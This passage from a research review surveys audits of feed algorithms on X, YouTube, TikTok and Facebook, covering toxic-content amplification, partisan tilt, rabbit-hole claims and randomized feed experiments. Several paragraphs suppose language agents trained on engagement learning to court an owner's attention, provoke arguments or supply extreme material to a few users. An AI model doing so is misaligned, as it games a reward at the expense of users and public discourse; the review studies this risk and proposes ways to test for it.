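A polarizing post, by their definition, sets social groups against each other in a moral conflict. Merely mentioning politics or religion does not count.

The 39 percent amplification of toxic posts is a small absolute change, from 3.9 percent of the feed to about 5.4 percent, or one extra toxic post in every 65. The 39 percent estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14 to 70 percent. The absolute increase in polarizing posts is larger, at about one extra post in 22, and is estimated more precisely.

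The average combines different results for left-leaning accounts, which saw 80 percent more toxic content in the ranked feed, and right-leaning accounts, which saw no clear change (the confidence interval runs from −17 to +12 percent). If the left-leaning accounts followed politer people, some of this gap could come from their lower baseline, because the same number of added toxic posts would be a larger percentage increase. For example, two additional toxic posts per hundred double a baseline of 2 percent but raise a baseline of 5 percent by only 40 percent.

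X did not respond consistently to an account's apparent age, gender or location. Morosini and colleagues gave some copies of each persona a different displayed age, a name suggesting another gender, or an internet address in another place, without changing the prompt. Averaged over the personas, these changes made almost no reliable difference, but they did affect particular personas, in varying directions. Of 252 separate effects, 26 were significant at the 5 percent level, about twice as many as expected by chance.

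All of the accounts were new, and the audit ran during an unusually political month. The accounts also chose whom to follow from X's page of suggestions, so X's software had influenced the chronological baseline before the first session. GPT-4o's likes and follows may also be a caricature of a progressive's or a conservative's. That doesn't invalidate the comparison between an account's two feeds, but it could change the size of the difference, because the ranker learned from those likes and follows.

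### Posts at odds with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked how the posts that X promotes compare with what its users care about, a broader question than whether X promotes hostility. In September and October 2024, they collected the ranked and chronological feeds of 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party.

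Their 19 values, including tradition, caring and hedonism, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Participants reported how much each value mattered to them, and a language model labelled the values that each post expressed. Among posts from accounts that a user followed, the researchers estimated how much more or less likely a post was to reach the For You feed if it expressed a given value. They then correlated the order in which X promoted the values with the order in which the user ranked them. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and −1 means they are reversed.

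The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated moderately with their own (0.30 on average), with no difference between the two parties. Among those same posts, the values in the ones X promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The table shows this second figure by party, alongside what users did themselves.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
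|---|---|---|
| Posts X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts X promoted, repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

These correlations are weak, and participants did not notice the mismatch. On average, members of both parties thought the feed promoted values slightly in line with their own, Republicans more so than Democrats.

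X most strongly promoted posts that expressed the values of following rules, the security of society and tradition, and it held back posts about caring, dependability and the protection of nature. A post can conflict with someone's values without being hostile. For example, a fond account of a church picnic could count as misaligned for a reader who ranks tradition last. The study therefore bears on whether ranking gives people what they say they care about, and only indirectly on animosity.

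The audit by Epstein and colleagues has one advantage over the others. It compared only posts from accounts that users followed, so a wider pool of strangers' posts cannot explain why X's selection ran slightly against users' values.

### Right-leaning accounts or agitating ones

Twitter's experiment and the tests with automated accounts both suggest that the ranked feed favours the right, before and after Musk's purchase. The ranker may favour right-leaning accounts for their politics, or it may favour agitating posts, which those accounts publish more often.

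Efstratiou and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using data Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023. The browser extension had recorded far more posts than people rated, and the full dataset covers about 205,000 appearances of posts from 63,400 accounts. Efstratiou and colleagues classed an account as left-leaning or right-leaning according to which participants followed it. For most of the analysis, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

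In the raw data, about 14 percent of the accounts in Democrats' ranked feeds leaned right, compared with about 7 percent expected from whom they followed. For Republicans, the share was about 57 percent, compared with an expected 50 percent. Participants from opposite sides saw the same accounts more often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Much of that overlap was Musk, whose account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. The satirical site The Onion, the Associated Press and *The New York Times* lost the most viewers in the ranked feed.

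The researchers then modelled which factors were associated with gaining or losing viewers in the ranked feed for 2,667 accounts. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each post stirred up conflict. On average, it judged that 30 percent of a right-leaning account's posts did, compared with 22 percent for a left-leaning account and 12 percent for a neutral one. Accounts that posted more of this material gained viewers in the ranked feed, while accounts that posted more about politics lost them. A reply or repost by Musk was associated with the largest gain, 1.5 additional viewers among the 376 participants. When the researchers controlled for these factors, right-leaning accounts did no better than neutral ones.

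That supports the agitation theory, but less than it first appears to. Left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones with the same factors in the model, so the right kept an advantage over the left. Including Musk's attention in the model helps explain the tilt, but users still see a tilted feed. Musk had interacted with 17 percent of the right-leaning accounts and 4 percent of the left-leaning ones. A ranker that spreads whatever the owner replies to will favour the right for as long as the owner does, even if it has no rule about politics.

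The measurements are rough, too. Gemini's judgments scored 0.7 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, when compared with one researcher's hand labels for 200 posts. The full statistical model accounts for about a quarter of the variation in gains and losses. Efstratiou and colleagues do not treat the associations as causal. They also found that government officials' accounts lost visibility in the ranked feed, which conflicts with Huszár's results. The two studies cover different years and countries and define official accounts differently.

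Morosini and colleagues found that right-leaning posts gained about as much among left-leaning automated accounts as among right-leaning ones, so X was not simply matching posts to each account's politics. Both explanations predict this result. A sharper test of them would pair equally agitating posts from the left and the right and compare how the ranker places them.

The importance of Musk's replies may be more relevant to language agents than the partisan question. An agent optimized to increase its reach on that version of the platform could have learned to seek his attention, and a filter for hostile language would not have prevented this.

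### What a reply signifies

X's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, so it matters why people reply. Li and Gao treat replies as thoughtful responses, while Epstein and colleagues suspect that many are confrontations. Participants in the Epstein study liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to hardly matched, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative.

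Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, the ranker treats the replies as interest and shows them more posts like those, and they reply to some of these too. Republicans would be less prone to it because the posts with the most engagement on X already lean toward their values.

The evidence for the loop is thin, with only 961 labelled actions by 149 people over 24 hours. Replies made up 6.8 percent of actions, and if that share holds for the labelled ones, the last row of the table is based on about 65 replies. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein called the study observational and said the partisan gap might also arise because X has more right-wing content overall. A ranker that promoted tradition and rule-following to everybody could also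 produce a gap, even if Democrats' replies had no effect on its ranking.

Stanford HAI's news article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the data when it says that people respond more to posts they object to than to posts they agree with. In the study, which Stanford HAI helped fund, people liked and reposted posts they agreed with more, and likes and reposts far outnumbered replies.

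The automated accounts could like posts, follow authors and open replies, but they never wrote replies. The left-leaning ones still saw 80 percent more toxic content in the ranked feed, so their own replies cannot have caused the difference. The ranker might have learned from the replies of real people who behaved like them. In that case, the feedback loop would operate across groups of similar users and would affect new users before they had replied to anything.

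The most direct support for the confrontation theory comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who could change the ranker. In a post responding to the study, quoted by 404 Media, Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to make them angry. According to Bier, X gave the predictor "a 15x boost" for posts by friends in July 2026, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. The post does not explain how X measured ragebait. The code that X released in August raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other, a fourfold increase, so Bier may have meant an increase of 15 points.

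A reply can show effort without showing approval. A retired nurse who spends ten minutes correcting a false post about vaccines has written a thoughtful reply to a post that provoked them. Li and Gao's finding that replies made up a larger share of responses to posts from reliable sources is compatible with this, because a newspaper's report on immigration can also collect hundreds of furious replies. The number of replies could therefore be a fair sign that a source is credible but a bad sign that the reader wants more posts like it.

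X's change treats replies to friends differently from replies to strangers, a distinction neither theory makes. Most language agents are strangers to most of their readers, so the new weights should reduce the reach an agent gains by provoking arguments. The weights won't help if an operator trains an agent directly on the number of replies it gets, because that number includes angry replies.

### Strangers' posts and a moving baseline

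Except for the study by Epstein and colleagues, the recent audits compare feeds that draw on different pools of posts. That difference alone can account for an audit's entire result. Suppose that half of the ranked feed comes from strangers, as Twitter reported in 2023, and that toxicity has no effect on the ranking. If 3.9 percent of posts from followed accounts and 7 percent of posts from strangers are toxic, the ranked feed will be about 5.5 percent toxic. An auditor would measure amplification of roughly 40 percent, almost exactly what Morosini and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their figure covers everything that changes when a user switches feeds.

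There is some evidence that posts from accounts a user does not follow affect the partisan tilt. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) ran 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 election campaign and found, as Efstratiou and colleagues report, that right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed posts to people who did not follow the author. The chronological feed also includes posts from accounts a user does not follow, because the accounts they do follow repost them. In one count by Efstratiou and colleagues, participants did not follow about four in ten of the accounts in their chronological feeds.

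A user has little reason to care which stage added the toxic posts, since the company's software also chose the strangers whose posts appear in the feed. The stage matters more for predicting what a language agent would learn, because the agent's reward depends on how much more engagement a toxic post gets than a civil one by the same author. Comparing whole feeds does not measure that difference.

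The chronological baseline also shifts over time. People tend to follow accounts they come across in the ranked feed, so after some months the chronological feed reflects the ranking too. Like the supply response, this makes the measured amplification smaller than the ranker's full effect. Milli and colleagues observed each participant's feeds at a single moment, and the automated accounts ran for 24 days, so neither audit can show whether the posts in a feed or the people reading them become angrier over a year.

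These results may not fully extend beyond X, where posts are mostly short and public, strangers can usually reply to them, and the ranker for years gave replies an unusually large weight. Video platforms rely heavily on viewing time, and people there often watch channels they have never followed. Auditors of those platforms need a different baseline, because the newest uploads from followed accounts would be a poor guide to what these viewers would have watched without recommendations.

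## Automated accounts and browsing records on YouTube and TikTok

YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70 percent of viewing time on the site. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in *The New York Times* that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Critics describe a rabbit hole in which each video leads to a slightly more extreme one, so that someone who came for workout tips ends up watching white nationalist videos.

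To test this, researchers need some idea of what the viewer would have watched without the recommendations. They have used comment histories, automated test accounts and browsing records. Their results differ largely because these methods make different assumptions about who is clicking.

### Movement between channel communities

The first large study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), sorted channels by hand into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "Alt-lite" denies being white supremacist but entertains white supremacist ideas, and the "Alt-right" openly supports them. The researchers then used 72 million comments to trace people across the channels, with 68 mainstream media channels for comparison.

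Among people who had commented only on the two milder communities' videos in 2017 and could still be traced in 2018, about 12 percent, or more than 60,000 people, commented on an Alt-right video in 2018. The figure for people who had commented only on the media channels' videos was about 5 percent. Roughly 40 percent of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had started out commenting only on the milder communities' videos.

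People were clearly moving toward the Alt-right, but a comment does not show whether the commenter found the video through a recommendation or some other way, such as a friend's link. The analysis also leaves out movement away from the Alt-right, so it does not measure net flow.

To examine the recommender itself, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who clicked on them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and taking five steps, this viewer came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts through suggested channels and about once in 2,000 through suggested videos. But the researchers collected the recommendations without logging in, so no viewing history influenced them. They acknowledge that personalization "could reveal a completely different picture". This is a serious gap, because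 the recommender is supposed to draw people down the rabbit hole by learning what each viewer will watch next.

### Accounts that follow every recommendation

Researchers can give test accounts a viewing history. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) had 100,000 accounts each watch 100 videos of one political leaning, for 30 seconds per video. They scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on the political figures followed by people who tweeted about each video. After watching the 100 videos, each account recorded its homepage and, from a starting video, played whatever YouTube offered next for 20 steps.

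The homepages largely matched the accounts' histories. The first recommendation was very left for 58 percent of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5 percent of the very-right ones. However, about 16 percent of the very-left accounts had a right-leaning video in first place.

Following the recommended next videos led less clearly to more extreme content. Compared with the start, very-right accounts got 70 percent more very-right recommendations at the first step, but only 37 percent more at the twentieth. Very-left accounts had no comparable rise. Among videos that matched an account's side, the average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. These shifts were statistically significant but tiny.

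The increase was clearer for videos from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These rose from 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, then declined. About 36 percent of the accounts encountered at least one such video. A low rate per recommendation can produce a figure that high, because an account that follows 20 recommendations, each with a 2 percent chance of being problematic, has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent, chance of encountering one. The lists are broad and include Intellectual Dark Web and socialist channels as well as white nationalist ones.

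*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, a 2022 preprint by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, states that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical" content, but the published version reports no meaningful increase in extremity.

Results from audits of this type also differ on which side YouTube favours. When Haroon and colleagues gave about thirty accounts equal amounts of very-left and very-right material, the homepage recommendations leaned heavily right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) reports a left lean from an audit with 360 accounts.

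### What browsers recorded

A test account that always plays the next video cannot measure how often people do so. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. About 36 percent of visits to far-right videos came directly from another YouTube video, 8 percent from the homepage, and 41 percent from outside YouTube. Recommendations could account for the first two groups, or up to about 44 percent of visits. The same total for other kinds of political video ranged from 37 to 51 percent, so far-right videos were not unusually dependent on the recommender.

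In sessions of 20 or more videos, far-right videos appeared almost evenly throughout, with slightly more near the start. If recommendations pulled people toward the far right, these videos should cluster near the end. Four fifths of all sessions consisted of a single video, so most were too short for a gradual shift toward far-right content. People who switched from one political community to another between months moved from right to left more often than from left to right.

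Three of this panel's four years came before YouTube announced, in January 2019, that it would recommend less "borderline" content. Defenders of the rabbit-hole theory can argue that later studies came too late to detect the effect, but that argument doesn't work against this panel. A stronger objection is that the records show which videos people watched but not which ones YouTube had offered them.

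Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, used a browser extension to record the videos 1,181 Americans watched between July and December 2020 and the recommendations beside each one. Only 6 percent of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on such channels. About 85 percent of views of extremist channels came from people who already subscribed to at least one. For "alternative" channels, a milder category that includes Joe Rogan's, the figure was 93 percent.

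About half of the visits to both kinds of channel came from outside YouTube, but so did 41 percent of visits to ordinary videos. Subscriptions therefore distinguish this audience much better than outside links do.

Chen and colleagues also defined "rabbit hole" strictly enough to count cases of it. They applied four conditions in turn, each narrowing the set of cases that remained.

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
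|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel by doing so | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One percent of participants followed a sequence that met all four conditions and ended on an extremist channel. Such sequences are rare among YouTube users as a whole, but these participants make up about a sixth of the 6 percent who watched any extremist channel. The researchers treat their counts as a lower bound, because someone whom YouTube led to a channel in 2018, and who then subscribed, would count in 2020 as having sought it out.

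### Counterfactual bots

Browsing records mix the viewer's choices with the recommender's, and ordinary test accounts leave the viewer out. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two methods to separate them. The procedure works as follows:

1. The researchers take a real person's record of 120 consecutive YouTube videos.
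2. Four logged-in test accounts with empty histories each watch the first 60. To YouTube, all four now look like the same viewer.
3. One account goes on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three stop imitating the person. One always plays the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
5. The researchers subtract the partisanship of the videos that each rule-following account watched from the partisanship of the person's own videos.

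A positive difference means the person's path was more partisan than the one the recommender would have supplied. All four accounts began with the same history, so that history cannot explain the difference.

The researchers ran this experiment on 125 histories, 93 of which came from heavy viewers of far-right channels. Such histories make up only about 1 percent of the total, so a random sample would have contained almost none. For centrist viewers, the four paths hardly differed. For far-right viewers, all three rule-following accounts watched videos that were less partisan than the ones the person watched. Each far-right video among the person's first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003 to this gap, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 30 such videos added about one standard deviation.

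A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user starts watching different videos. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage 90 videos later. A longer far-right history of 120 videos slowed the change on the homepage but made no difference in the sidebar.

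These results conflict with Haroon's less than they first appear to, because a recommender can offer a partisan viewer many partisan videos and still offer fewer than that viewer would choose. Haroon's accounts had no real person for comparison, so the study could measure how many partisan videos were recommended but not whether a viewer would have chosen more.

The method treats the last 60 videos in each history as the person's preference, but the person may have found many of them through YouTube's recommendations. The experiment therefore compares people choosing videos with a recommender's help to automated accounts following recommendations with no person choosing. It can't show what the same person would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations. The accounts also went through months of viewing in two or three days, and the experiment took place in early 2023, well after YouTube's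 changes.

### The amplification paradox

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to explain why so few people follow the paths to extreme videos that some audits find. The simulated recommender uses collaborative filtering, which suggests items chosen by people with similar histories. Each simulated user gets more benefit from some items than from others. Simulated users who follow the suggestions blindly end up at niche content, including extreme content. Those who choose for themselves rarely pick it, because it benefits them little. The recommender learns from those choices and may then show extreme items less often.

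An invented example shows how much an automated account's viewing can differ from a person's. Suppose that one video in every list of ten is extreme. An account that picks at random will watch, on average, two extreme videos in 20 picks. A viewer who is 50 times less likely to pick the extreme video than any one of the other nine will choose it about once in 450 picks. An auditor who used the random account would conclude that the list promotes extremism, even though this viewer almost never watches the extreme videos.

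A simulation cannot show how much of the real disagreement this explains. Still, the explanation fits the data from Chen's browser extension, in which people watching other kinds of videos almost never followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) concludes from the YouTube literature that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content", which is also consistent with this explanation because a pathway can exist even if hardly anyone follows it. However, the protection depends on users' tastes, so it is weakest for people who like the problematic content.

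### Slanted recommendations and political views

None of these studies measures whether the videos change anyone's mind. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* by controlling the recommendations. Participants began with one video, which they could watch or skip, and then chose the next from a list of four. They could choose up to five videos. The researchers pruned and rewired YouTube's real recommendation network to make two versions. In the slanted version, three of the four options usually shared the perspective of the last video and one opposed it. In the balanced version, two shared it and two opposed it.

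The slant had limited effects on polarization. Participants chose for themselves at each step, so they could resist the recommendations in a way that automated accounts don't. But one sitting of five videos is a weak test of a theory about habits, and someone who watches far-right channels for hours every week may respond differently.

### Sixty-eight accounts on TikTok

TikTok plays one video at a time, so its viewers choose mainly by watching or swiping away. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) examined how TikTok feeds change over days. The study used 68 accounts with US internet addresses in September 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-four had an interest in one side of one polarizing topic: the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or American politics. The other four were interested in both sides of American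 politics.

Each account searched for its topic and watched at least 25 matching videos in full. After waiting a day, it spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's "For You" page for nine or 15 days. GPT-4.1, a language model, classified each video as matching the account's interest or not, based on the video's description and audio transcript. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the matching videos and skipped the rest after a second or two. The 64 one-sided accounts also watched and liked cooking videos, which served as a neutral comparison.

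The researchers measured three kinds of drift. Preference-aligned drift is a change in the share of the feed that matches any of the account's interests, including cooking. Polarization-topic drift is a change in the balance between the polarizing topic and cooking, on a scale from −1 (all cooking) to 1 (all polarizing). Polarization-stance drift is a change in the balance between the two sides of the topic, on a similar scale.

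Half of the one-sided accounts began with 25 cooking videos and 25 on their polarizing topic. Videos on these two subjects soon made up about 70 percent of their feeds, and nearly all were about cooking. Another 25 videos on the polarizing topic three days later barely changed their feeds. The other half began with the polarizing topic alone, and their feeds depended heavily on which topic it was.

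| Topic | Topic videos recommended to eight accounts over 15 days | Balance with cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | Cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first, then cooking led after five days |
| American politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead throughout |

Popularity alone doesn't explain the differences in the table, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and for American politics had similar numbers of uses. TikTok may be holding back topics that attract misinformation. Accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos were shown an average of only two vaccine videos of any kind in 15 days.

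Accounts interested in one political side mostly received videos from that side, with occasional videos from the other. The balance did not drift, and TikTok treated left and right about equally. The four accounts that liked both sides received mostly left-leaning videos. Their stance score went from about −0.7 to about −0.8, which means that left-leaning videos grew from about 85 to 90 percent of the political videos. Given the search terms, most of these videos were presumably critical of Donald Trump. Most of the imbalance was there from the start, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that the news at the time may explain part of it.

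*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) reports the opposite imbalance in 2024, with test accounts receiving a Republican skew. Its researchers modelled what likes, shares, comments and views alone would predict, to rule out a simple popularity effect. Pecher and colleagues cite related work from that election in which the skew came mainly from videos attacking the other party. Perhaps TikTok's feed favours attacks on whichever party holds the presidency, but two audits with different designs are weak evidence for that.

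The accounts' script strongly influenced these results. The accounts liked every recipe they were shown, which gave TikTok good reason to send more. Someone looking for climate denial who swipes past the recipes might get a different feed. *Normalizing toxicity* (2025) reports a very different result from a test of this kind. Its researchers simulated four types of young user, and the share of misogynistic videos on their "For You" pages rose from 13 to 56 percent in five days. The rise was steepest for the type defined by loneliness and the type defined by radical views. For the other two types, softer videos later began to replace the overtly misogynistic ones.

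Morosini and colleagues let a language model decide how to react to each post on X, which makes an account less predictable than a fixed script does. The researchers still have to decide what kind of person the model should imitate.

### An agent that answers one person

Like these feeds, a language agent in a private conversation adapts to one person, and several findings suggest that it could give that person what they already want without leading them to want something more extreme. YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than the choices of its most partisan viewers, far-right videos did not become more common as sessions went on, and TikTok sent thousands of political videos to one-sided accounts without making their feeds more one-sided. An agent rewarded for engagement might similarly settle at the level of anger its user already has.

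Other findings count against this, because the systems recommended content that did not reflect the histories they were given. About a third of Haroon's centrist accounts encountered at least one problematic channel, though nothing in their histories gave a reason to recommend it. The simulated young users in *Normalizing toxicity* saw far more misogyny after five days than at the start. On TikTok, showing equal interest in both political sides led to a feed mostly from one side.

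User choice, which helps explain the amplification paradox, also gives people less protection when they use a language agent. A YouTube viewer can skip an extreme video and click another in the list, and the recommender learns from that choice. A chatbot usually gives one reply, so a user who dislikes its tone but keeps talking may seem to approve.

Even an agent that only responds to demand could produce a lot of extreme material for a few people. In Chen's data, a tiny minority did most of the extremist viewing, and an agent could write new material for such people whenever they asked. A test that averages over ordinary users would barely detect this, which is why the counterfactual-bot study included so many heavy viewers.

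Developers who test agents on simulated users face the same problem as the auditors, because a simulated user who answers every message with enthusiasm is like an account that plays every video. The counterfactual method would be fairly easy to adapt. A tester could copy a real conversation up to its thirtieth message, continue one copy with an agent trained on engagement and the other with the same model before that training, and compare the hostility of their replies. To measure forgetting, the tester could have the simulated user change the subject from immigration to gardening and count how many messages pass before the agent stops bringing up immigration.

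## Experiments that switch a feed algorithm on or off

Milli and colleagues measured how people felt about the two political sides right after reading posts from Twitter's feeds. Other researchers have tested for lasting effects by randomly assigning people to different feeds for weeks and then asking about their politics.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) reports the best-known of these experiments, which Guess and colleagues ran with Meta. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some participants saw the newest posts first and the rest kept the usual ranked feed. The experiment included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from the lead author's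 school.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that people on the chronological feed spent an average of 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. They also liked, commented and shared less. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that participants on the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

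The content people saw also changed, but not all in one direction. The table shows the results for Facebook, converted in the last column into amplification by the ranked feed.

| Content on Facebook | Chronological feed compared with ranked feed | Amplification by the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sources | 69% higher | −41% |
| Political content | 15% higher | −13% |
| Uncivil content | Almost half lower | Just under +100% |
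| Politically like-minded sources | 48.1% of content, down from 53.7% | +12% |
| Sources from the other side | 18.7% of content, down from 20.7% | +11% |

Facebook's ranking algorithm therefore nearly doubled the share of uncivil posts and reduced the share of untrustworthy ones. Each kind made up only about 3 percent of the ranked feed, so the shares changed by one or two percentage points. On Instagram, the chronological feed also contained more political content and about 20 percent more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed.

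The result for untrustworthy sources may have little to do with engagement. Cunningham and colleagues, who include staff from several platforms, point out that Facebook's ranking also used measures of quality, such as fact-checkers' labels. So the finding is no reason to expect an agent rewarded only with likes and replies to avoid falsehood.

None of this had a detectable effect on issue polarization, affective polarization or political knowledge. The estimated effect on affective polarization was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations.

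That rules out a large, fast effect, but not a slow one. Boxell and colleagues estimate that affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or less than 0.03 SD a year. Participants in the experiment answered the attitude questions after about six weeks on average. If social media feeds had caused the entire national trend, six weeks of it would come to about 0.003 SD, far too little for even this experiment to detect. (They can't have caused all of it, since it began long before they existed.)

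The project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had not changed. In UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), they suggested that the change may have been too short, that the platforms had already been around too long, or that people get political information from many other places.

Two companion experiments changed other parts of the Facebook feed over the same three months. One removed all reshared posts. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but their polarization did not change. The other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This also reduced uncivil content and misinformation, but had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance.

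### Meta's emergency measures

The ranked feed, which served as the comparison, changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) objects that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

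Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track how often Facebook users saw articles from more than a thousand news outlets. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 percent lower than in the surrounding months. They conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the difference Guess and colleagues found.

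A rough calculation suggests that the measures could explain part of the difference but not all of it. The untrustworthy share was 41 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24 percent for the whole experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 22 percent. But the measures overlapped with at most about 51 of the experiment's 91 days, which puts the gap without them nearer 32 percent.

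This calculation mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy". Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with two or more reports against them. The exact timing of most of the 63 changes is not public, and a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

The emergency measures also matter for the attitude results. Participants who moved to the chronological feed were leaving a ranked feed that Meta had temporarily made more cautious, so the experiment provides less evidence about the feed people had before and after the election.

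Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted on Slashdot as *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. An editor at *Science*, which published the paper, said the paper did not need a correction but worried about how people would cite it before the 2024 election.

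These replies mostly concern independence, a separate controversy. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, who called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, reject a later claim that such research gave companies control over how variables were coded. Even with complete freedom, the academics could have compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the ranked one.

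### Turning X's algorithm on

Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people lose a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people gain one. They could do this because 24 percent of their participants were already using X's chronological feed.

The researchers recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov in July 2023, without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned each person to the chronological or the ranked feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked feed. About 85 percent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

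Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD. It also moved several political views in a conservative direction: policy priorities by 0.11 SD, views on the war in Ukraine by 0.12 SD and views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump by 0.08 SD. Because a few effects can appear by chance in a study with many outcomes, it matters that an index combining all the questions on policy and current events also moved, by 0.12 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

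Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Engagement fell by about 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant, and the political index barely changed.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share of own policy priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
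| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held negative views of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The missing reversal is unlikely to be due to a lack of data, because the group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large as the other group. For that larger group, turning the algorithm off moved the political index by an estimated 0.017 SD in the conservative direction. If turning the algorithm off simply undid the effect of turning it on, the estimate should have been close to −0.12 SD.

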